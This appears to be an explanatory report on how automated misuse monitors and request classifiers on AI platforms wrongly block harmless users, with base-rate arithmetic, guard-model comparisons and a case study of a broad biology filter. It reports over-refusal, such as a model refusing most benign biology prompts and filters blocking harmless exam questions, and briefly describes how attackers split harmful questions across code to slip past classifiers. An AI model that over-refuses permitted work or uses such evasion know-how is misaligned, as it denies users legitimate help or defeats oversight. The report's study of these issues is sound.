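# Who bears the cost when automated misuse monitors on AI platforms make mistakes

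## What misuse monitors do and what counts as a mistake

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prohibit uses such as weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, planning violence and the sexual exploitation of children. Enforcement is mostly automated because there is too much traffic for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes detection systems that have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

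A *misuse monitor* is any automated system that looks for forbidden use of an AI product and triggers a response, such as a declined request, a closed account or, in rare cases, a report to the police. Monitors make mistakes both by stopping people who were doing nothing wrong and by letting some attackers through. Who is harmed by a mistake depends a good deal on which monitor made it and what the company does with the result.

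### One request, several monitors

Suppose a developer who maintains a hospital's appointment system asks an AI coding assistant to check whether an intruder could get past the login page. The hospital has authorised the test, but nothing in her request proves that, and an intruder could type the same words.

Some checks run before a customer sends the model a prompt. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and it lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban. These checks depend on who and where the customer appears to be, not on what they want from the model.

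Her request then reaches the language model, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests. A refusal that results from this training is called a *model refusal*. Hacking requests are hard for the model to judge because much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI explains its approach in the February 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company trained the model to help with dual-use security work and to refuse unauthorised destructive actions on other people's systems. For riskier dual-use requests, the model gives the most helpful answer it can without the dangerous detail.

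A *request classifier* is a separate model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange and can block it at once. OpenAI built two tiers of these around GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier checks whether text is about cybersecurity, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the text that is. It passes what it catches to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the exchange as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning) or harmful action. The hospital developer's request could count as low-risk or high-risk dual use, depending on how far she wants the test to go.

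*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Anthropic. A probe that takes little compute reads the language model's internal activations on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The classifiers score replies together with the prompts that produced them, because attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across innocent-looking functions in a codebase and have the model reassemble it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as an old security script in the hospital's code might.

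These two layers are easy to confuse from the outside. Anthropic tells software developers that classifier blocks are distinct from the model's own refusals, but both are labelled "refusal". A developer has to read another field to learn which classifier fired.

The last layer reviews an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI keeps a running tally of each account's risk, issues strikes and escalates cases to expert reviewers. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose a campaign whose individual steps all look harmless. This kind of review is a problem for the hospital developer, because a month of honest security testing also looks worse as a whole than any single request in it.

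Account-level judgments affect how the earlier layers treat new requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for a later and more capable model, says that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of security requests. A run of false flags can therefore make further refusals more likely.

### What each response costs a wrongly flagged person

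A user whose request is refused loses one answer and the time it takes to rephrase, and sometimes has to pay for the request as well. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free unless the block comes midway through a reply.

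OpenAI may also slow users down by running additional checks on their requests. For some GPT-5.6 models, if an account has a lot of recent activity that looks risky, these checks can apply to every request it makes, including those unrelated to security or biology. The checks expire after a while, but more activity of the same kind extends them, and OpenAI gives no fixed duration.

With a *fallback*, the company sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, a model whose abilities in biology and hacking it considers dangerous if misused. The user sees a notice and gets an answer from an older or weaker model, which stays selected for the rest of the conversation. She can switch back, but the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Her loss is hard to measure because she never sees the answer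 the stronger model would have given.

A warning takes nothing away directly, but it creates uncertainty, especially when it comes without reasons. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users with details. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, complained that a warning had identified neither the prompt nor the rule at issue. The user no longer knew how to keep building ordinary features such as logins and backups. In another post, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying subscriber feared suspension. Two posts don't show how common this is, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the warnings were wrong.

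A suspension temporarily stops work and can affect far more people than the one who triggered it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes what can happen to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models. If a customer has not assigned each of its users an identifier, suspicious activity by one user can cause the entire organisation to lose access to the models concerned for up to seven days, unless support staff restore it sooner.

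Bans are more severe because they can extend beyond a single account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though the type of violation may restrict what they can retrieve. The two companies give different impressions of how often they ban users. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company bans users only for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, under policies that include its location rules.

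The most severe response is a report to authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when staff judge that a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. If an appeal succeeds, the company can restore the person's account, but investigators will still know their name.

### Why a good monitor can be wrong most of the time

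A *false positive* is a harmless use that the monitor treats as misuse. A *false negative* is a real misuse that the monitor lets through. Two different numbers describe how bad the false positives are, and people often take one for the other. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless uses that the monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged uses that really are misuse. What connects them is the *base rate*, the share of all use that is misuse:

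precision = (base rate × share of misuse caught) ÷ (base rate × share of misuse caught + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are misuse and the monitor catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges by mistake. This means 90 of about 590 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, there are about 3,800 mistaken flags, and precision drops to about 2%.

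The two rates come from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that their newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. Both rates count every flag, including any that caught real misuse. This makes little difference, since precision only rises from 15% to 18% if the 90 correct flags are part of the 500. The base rate matters much more, and the 100 in a million used here is an assumption.

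| Misuse per million exchanges | False-positive rate | Misuse caught (90%) | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example of a detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3%, although the detector hasn't changed. The area under the ROC curve, a standard summary score for detectors, would be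 the same in both cases.

Most of a mediocre monitor's flags can be wrong even when the base rate is high. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring with language models, assumes that 8% of queries are unethical, 800 times the rate in the worked example. Two of the models it covers, Qwen3-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B, still had precision below 50%.

So a monitor can leave 99.95% of harmless exchanges alone even though about 85% of its flags are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes, for example, that many more false alarms may be acceptable when a flag prompts a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls. By the same reasoning, 15% precision might be tolerable if a flag triggers a fallback, but would be indefensible if it triggers a police report that no human has reviewed.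 OpenAI says it tuned its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex to catch as much as possible at the expense of precision. On a deliberately difficult test set, precision was 37% for prompts and 24% for replies.

The arithmetic doesn't show who receives the false flags. If the 500 flags are spread across 500 people, each person loses one answer and probably forgets about it. But if 25 security testers get 20 each, all 25 look like repeat offenders in the account-level review.

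### Three things users call a mistake

Sometimes a classifier's decision contradicts the rules it was trained on. Anthropic trains its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a written set of rules that separates content to block from content to allow. If the rules permit a question about a blood test and the classifier flags it anyway, the classifier is wrong by the company's own standard. Clearer rules, better training examples and retraining help reduce these errors, and a human reviewer can spot them.

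In other cases the classifier does what the company intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a *safety margin* of content that the company judges very likely benign but blocks on purpose because it lies near dangerous content. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology. The company counts blocks inside the margin as false positives, which is right if the question is whether the use was harmless. But a classifier that followed the rules perfectly would still block every harmless request in the margin. To prevent these blocks, the company has to redraw the boundary or offer *verified access*, meaning looser filters for users who prove their identity and profession. Verification is also the more natural remedy for legitimate dual-use work, where the content is dangerous and the use is harmless only because of who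 is asking.

Some mistakes come from technical faults rather than judgments about content. A software bug led OpenAI's systems to wrongly flag some Codex users for cyber abuse. Retraining or a new policy would not have helped. The company has to fix the bug, use its records to identify the affected users, and restore them all together without waiting for appeals.

Users usually can't tell which of these has happened, and the standard advice helps with only one of them. OpenAI suggests retrying a blocked request with a narrower scope and without unnecessary exploit detail, but notes that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. Rephrasing may get a misread request through, but it won't fix a bug, and a request that the rules cover on purpose should be blocked again however it is worded. An appeal against a safety-margin block can fail for the same reason, since the reviewer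 may be correctly applying the policy to someone who did no harm.

### Who can end up paying

The flagged user is affected first and can lose answers, time, money or an account. Other people often depend on her work. If the hospital built its coding assistant on OpenAI's models and did not identify each staff member separately, her tests could cause her colleagues to lose access as well. Her employer pays for the delay. Patients may also be harmed if the appointment system stays vulnerable for longer or a clinician has to use a weaker model's answer.

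False negatives mainly harm people who never used the product, such as the owners of a breached network or the targets of violence that somebody planned with a chatbot's help. Accepting more false positives may not always protect these people. OpenAI warns in its system card that false positives add to the volume that automated systems and human reviewers must work through, which can delay the detection of truly malicious actors. Past some point, a more sensitive monitor may therefore hurt both innocent users and potential victims.

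The company pays for reviewers and computing power, and it loses revenue when customers leave. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to computing costs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite that increase and the 0.38% refusal rate as limits on the classifiers' practical use. But the company also sets the threshold, and it can choose which burdens to bear itself. Anthropic says that waiting for much more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It instead released the model with the broad filter, so the company and most of its customers avoided the delay, but biologists had to deal with the false positives.

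## How often request classifiers block harmless use

Published error rates for request classifiers range from 0.05% of all traffic to more than a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions. Both figures come from Anthropic, for two versions of the same kind of filter. Much of the gap exists because the researchers tested the filters on different requests.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

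*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. Its constitution lists content to block, mainly how to obtain, make or spread the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry, common medications and the chemistry of cooking. The allowed content also includes ransomware and fake IDs, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and other safeguards are meant to handle other dangers.

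A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes requests and replies for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these to add variety, and mix in harmless examples bought from outside contractors. None of the harmless examples come from real users' conversations. If working chemists ask for something that neither the rule-writers nor the contractors thought of, the classifier's training data will contain no example of it marked as harmless.

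The team used this material to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply and, after every token, estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the reply is cut off. With a lower threshold, the company catches more misuse but also stops more harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs to catch as much misuse as possible within fixed limits on false positives, such as a rise of at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The average false-positive rate therefore partly reflects limits they set beforehand.

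Training on the list of allowed content improved detection by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can run at a more sensitive setting without exceeding its limit. Early experiments also suggested that developers could repair mistakes by finding the topics that the classifier wrongly blocks, adding them to the allowed list, and retraining.

In automated tests, the system blocked over 95% of attempted misuse with the classifiers, up from 14% without them. That improvement is the reason for accepting some false positives.

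### Screening in two stages

For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with its prompt. This worked better but took 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team put a probe that needs little compute in front of it.

The probe works on activations, the numbers a language model computes as it writes each token. It multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't cause a harmless reply to be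 blocked.

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. It ended up flagging 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on:

5.5% escalated × 0.9% of those flagged ≈ 0.05% of all traffic

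If each escalation had been a refusal, users would have lost 110 times as many answers. A probe working alone could use a stricter threshold and refuse less, but it would miss more misuse. The cascade eases this trade-off because a mistaken escalation uses a little of the company's computing power rather than denying the user an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to referring a request to a manager.

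Adding a second classifier is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. At the same refusal rate, the probe and separate classifier together also caught more misuse than either alone. But the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage can correct this, but the probe still supplies more than half of the final score, so scientists may still be at a disadvantage.

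A cascade also misses any misuse that its first stage lets through, because the second stage never sees it. If each stage caught 95% of the misuse that reached it, the two together would catch only about 90%. This is why the probe has to escalate generously, even though most of what it escalates is harmless.

Anthropic estimates that the 2026 system adds about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% figure by applying Anthropic's prices to 1,000 sampled exchanges. The average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600, so most of the extra cost came from having a second model read long prompts. The cost fell because the 2026 system includes a more efficient classifier and uses its expensive classifier for only about one exchange in 18.

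### What 0.38% and 0.05% measure

Anthropic describes the 2026 result as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the measurements don't support such a precise comparison.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 0.38% figure from 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They compared the refusal rate with the classifiers to that of the model alone, so conversations the model would have refused anyway didn't count. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the 2025 system that this was too few to be statistically significant.

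The filter in that test also covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to broader rules that included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An early prototype, tuned to let as little through as possible, refused about 44%.

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is the share of all queries that their system flagged, including any that the model would have refused by itself. They measured it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic but its decisions did not take effect.

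Neither team reports checking whether the flagged requests were harmless. This omission hardly changes the averages, but it means nobody learned what the flagged people were trying to do.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide a closer comparison. They rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic, against 0.050% for the new system, a drop of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. This comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models at different times. Still, the evidence that the new system uses less compute and catches more misuse is much stronger than the evidence that it cut false positives by 87%.

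### How a low average can hide a high rate

A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for a single request it is. Over many requests it adds up. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a mistaken block, a user with 1,000 exchanges has this chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

Someone who sends 50 harmless requests each working day reaches 1,000 in about a month. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.38% of exchanges, the chance of at least one block in that month would be about 98%. Anthropic uses a rate per session for Fable 5, which will be higher than the same classifier's rate per exchange because one session can contain many exchanges.

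Real exchanges aren't independent, however, because the same people tend to trigger the classifier repeatedly. As a result, fewer than 39% of users ever see a block, but those who do are blocked more often.

A second calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that 1% of traffic comes from people who work close to a forbidden topic, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 30% of their exchanges. For everyone else, it wrongly blocks 0.01%. The average is:

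(1% × 30%) + (99% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.31%

Of a million harmless exchanges, 10,000 come from specialists, and the classifier blocks 3,000 of those. It blocks 99 of the other 990,000. Specialists therefore account for 1% of the traffic and about 97% of the false blocks. The company could still truthfully report that its classifier allows 99.7% of harmless exchanges.

A group's block rate can't exceed the average rate divided by the group's share of traffic. If the average is 0.05%, a group that accounts for 1% of traffic can have at most 5% of its exchanges blocked, but a group that accounts for 0.1% could have up to half of its exchanges blocked. Such a group could be a profession or the speakers of a particular dialect.

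The 30% in this example is an assumption, but the 2025 classifier came close to it in one of Sharma and colleagues' tests. They tested the chemical-weapons filter on exam questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with a chemistry section, and GPQA, which has much harder graduate-level questions. They also used 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat.

| Classifier | Tested on | Share blocked |
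|---|---|---|
| 2025, chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points on top of the model's refusals |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | 1,000 WildChat chemistry conversations | 3.4 points on top of the model's refusals |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| 2026 production system | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |

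The classifiers added about nine times as many refusals on ordinary users' chemistry conversations as on general traffic. The model alone refused 3.6% of these conversations, and the classifiers raised the total to roughly 7%. The exam questions are a better test of mistaken blocking because they are almost certainly harmless. The filter let most basic chemistry questions through but blocked one in four advanced questions, so the burden is greater for users with more expertise.

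Sharma and colleagues think this mainly reflects a limit on what the classifier can understand. When they used larger classifiers that caught the same share of misuse, false positives on the chemistry questions generally fell, but larger classifiers also cost more to run. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 2026 system's 0.05% by subject, so it is unclear how much chemists have benefited from the improvement.

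### The same trade-off in open guard models

Companies that don't build their own request classifier can download a *guard model*, a classifier that anyone can install in front of a language model. Guard models' errors are easier to study than those of closed systems because outsiders can run the models on public tests.

Developers usually compare guard models by F1 score, which combines precision and the share of misuse caught:

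F1 = 2 × precision × share caught ÷ (precision + share caught)

The F1 score is convenient for ranking guards but is a poor measure of how often they flag harmless prompts. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a guard that catches every harmful prompt and wrongly flags 111 harmless ones has an F1 of 90%. A guard that catches 409 harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones has the same F1, but its false-positive rate is zero rather than 22%.

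*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a small guard with 0.8 billion parameters. The guard averages an F1 of 90.9% across seven public tests, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, reaches an F1 of 87.0%, and Meta's LlamaGuard4 reaches 75.9%.

About 92% of the guard's flags on these tests are correct, but the tests contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does. If 100 in every million exchanges are misuse, as assumed earlier, a guard with the same error rates would correctly flag about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 43,000 harmless exchanges. The real number of false flags would probably be lower, because public tests include many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Even so, a guard with these error rates would be better used to select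 requests for a second look than to refuse them outright.

To avoid false positives, Astroware AI generated harmless counterparts for every kind of harmful request, on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. For example, requests about committing arson have counterparts about investigating fires, which also mention accelerants and ignition points. The aim is to train the guard to respond to what people want to do rather than the words they use. Nearly half of the training examples are harmless requests close to a forbidden topic.

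The report gives two conflicting sets of figures for a larger version, with 4 billion parameters, and they happen to illustrate the trade-off. In the first set, the larger guard wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless prompts and misses 9.6% of harmful ones. In the second, it wrongly flags 4.7% and misses 7.7%. Compared with the small guard, the extra size mainly benefits harmless users if the first set is right. If the second is right, the larger guard catches more misuse but also wrongly flags more harmless prompts. The overall F1 is about 92% in both sets.

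Some of these apparent errors are mistakes in the tests. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with the official label. Where the guard had missed something labeled harmful, the company judged the label wrong 77% of the time. One prompt it considered mislabeled asked for a joke about men. Where the guard had flagged something labeled harmless, the company judged the label wrong in only 3% of cases. The company was grading its own product against its own rules, so it had an interest in the first result. The finding that nearly all of the guard's false positives were real is more believable because it counts against the product.

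Measured error rates depend as much on the test as on the guard. On the English part of the company's own multilingual test, the small guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts and missed 0.3% of harmful ones. Its false-positive rate was much higher in some other languages. A buyer who saw only the 4.3% figure would have badly underestimated how often the guard flags harmless prompts.

### Specialist requests are hard to label

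General tests contain few questions that only a professional would ask. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. A language model wrote harmful and harmless requests around technical terms collected from Wikipedia. One harmful request is for ways to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. A guard that doesn't know the term is unlikely to recognise the fraud.

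Most general-purpose guards did worse here than the team's own specialist guard:

| Guard | F1 on specialist prompts |
|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 71.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5% |

ExpGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. Even so, tools that scored near zero caught almost nothing, since a tool that flagged everything would score 67% on a test in which half the items are harmful. Choi and colleagues designed their test to find missed harm, and its results don't show how often these guards would block staff at a hospital or a bank.

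Their labels also show why that would be difficult to measure. Three language models labelled each item, and at least two had to agree on the category. Experts checked only the finance items, and those experts were co-authors who worked in banking. One example asks for the exact procedure for Durkan's test, in which a clinician presses on the wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. One model labelled the request harmless, but the other two labelled it harmful on the grounds that an untrained person might misdiagnose themselves, so it counts as harmful under the majority rule.

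Flagging that request from a medical student would plainly be a mistake, but a test with these labels would count it as a success. If developers train guards to score well on such labels, the guards may gain medical knowledge but also obstruct clinicians more often.

### What over-refusal benchmarks show

Another group of tests contains only harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *Over-refusal* is the tendency to refuse such requests because they resemble harmful ones.

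XSTest and OR-Bench are two widely used tests of how often models refuse safe prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, tested its models on 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another language model then classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts that received either kind of refusal.

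*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. It found the classic over-refusal collections "close to saturated", meaning that they leave little room to tell current models apart. The study recorded blocks by the provider's classifiers separately from model refusals, which avoids counting a classifier's decision as the model's.

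Over-refusal still occurs. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, including 12 that it classed as benign, which each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Because there were only 12 such prompts, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models refuse benign biology requests in general.

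Both models refused in all 120 trials outside the benign group, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Sonnet 4.6. Its extra false positives therefore added no protection on this small test.

By contrast, three models from other companies, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro, each refused less than 1% of all the prompts, including those outside the benign group. They would rarely have blocked a biologist, but they rarely blocked more worrying requests either. Their leniency also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. Under one alternative framing, Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

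## Biology and medicine under a deliberately broad filter

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it gave the model's biology and chemistry filter a safety margin wide enough to block most harmless questions. Anthropic narrowed the filter two months later, which gives a rough idea of how much of the original blocking was avoidable.

### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes one model in two versions. Selected partners get Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, and everyone else gets Fable 5. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on most requests about biology and chemistry. It did the same for flagged cybersecurity requests and suspected distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a rival).

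Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research outside that set, and because models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a small virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. Gene therapies use this virus as a carrier, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

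In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The broad filter was therefore a precaution against a threat that Anthropic took seriously but had not placed in its highest tier.

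Most customers gained from the earlier release, and Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Here too, a low average can include a high rate for a few people. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions, the filter could have interrupted all of their sessions while the overall rate stayed below 5%.

Customers who never triggered a classifier also lost some privacy. Anthropic began to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, partly to detect new attacks and find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data.

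Fable 5 had been available for only about 40 days when Anthropic announced a narrower filter in early August, so users had little time to get used to the earlier one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June, and the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

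### Who ran into it

Rob Patro writes genomics software, including salmon, a widely used program that estimates how much of each RNA molecule a sample contains. On the day Fable 5 launched, he wanted its help rewriting salmon in Rust, a newer programming language. He spent some time on a detailed plan with instructions for implementation and testing, but Fable 5 immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8 (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*).

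Patro wanted software engineering, and the only biology in it was the program's purpose. But a filter for requests "related to" biology can easily cover that too. He had already rewritten several of his lab's other programs, mostly with the help of Opus models. He lost the use of the stronger model and some of his time, but the new version of salmon did eventually appear.

Others lost work that was already under way. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards for various users and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The blocking also became a running joke, with one user writing that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

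Some of the criticism came from inside Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the month before, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. These accounts don't show how often the filter blocked harmless requests.

### A test with 120 exam questions

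An unsigned report from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to measure this. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Anthropic's researchers had used on their 2025 classifier. They sent each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asking for only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether each request returned an answer or an error, so nobody had to judge the replies. As a control, they put the same questions to Opus 4.8.

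Because 15 questions is a small sample, the table includes 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals use the testers' counts and Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
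| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 36% | 28–45% |
| All subjects, Opus 4.8 (control) | 0 of 120 | 0% | 0–3% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes, one about how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after hard exercise, and one about how many phases can coexist in a mixture. None of these seems likely to help an attacker.

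The overall block rate of 36% doesn't mean much, because it depends on how many subjects of each kind the testers included. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it would have been 57%. The contrast between subjects is more informative. The filter blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%, with an interval of 59% to 81%) in the four subjects close to biology and chemistry, and none in the other subjects.

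The sample is too small to establish that the filter blocks high-school biology more often than virology, though the testers emphasized this difference. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The intervals also assume a random sample, but the testers took the first 15 questions in each list. They acknowledge that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time, so the figures describe the filter only as it was in the first days after launch.

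Still, the filter blocked far more chemistry than Anthropic's 2025 classifier, which blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions. Even the low end of the interval for Fable 5 is 36%.

Anthropic had said that it would block most of biology, so blocking the giraffe question was correct under its own rules. For the same reason, this test can't settle whether the testers were right to conclude that the classifier couldn't tell research biology from a mention of biological concepts. It is odder that the filter let through 4 of 15 virology questions, since virology was one of the subjects Anthropic was most concerned about. Those four questions were harmless, so letting them through did no damage, but it suggests that the filter's boundary was inconsistent as well as broad.

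### What a fallback costs

A fallback does little harm when the weaker model is good enough. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 exam questions, and a student who has Opus explain her biology homework probably loses only the moment it takes to read the notice. Fallback suits an imprecise classifier in this respect, because most of the questions the classifier flags by mistake will be easy ones that a weaker model handles well.

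Researchers lose more, and Anthropic published some of the evidence. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, its scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers also found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, though that figure isn't relative to Opus. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but because Fable 5 is the same underlying model, the results give some idea of what the filter withheld from biologists.

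Whether biologists were worse off depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, so relative to that outcome, the fallback left them no worse off. Compared with a launch under a more precise filter, they missed out on the benefits of a better model that their colleagues in other fields enjoyed. The first comparison is a fair defence of the launch decision, but it assumes that the fallback works.

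In the exam-question test, however, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* recorded hard errors, with a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and no answer from Opus. A user who had stayed with Opus 4.8 would have got an answer to every question, so the newer model was worse than the old one for these requests. The testers also warned that when one AI agent hands out work to several others, a single error of this kind can stop the whole job. For example, a pipeline that summarises a thousand medical papers might fail on the third paper.

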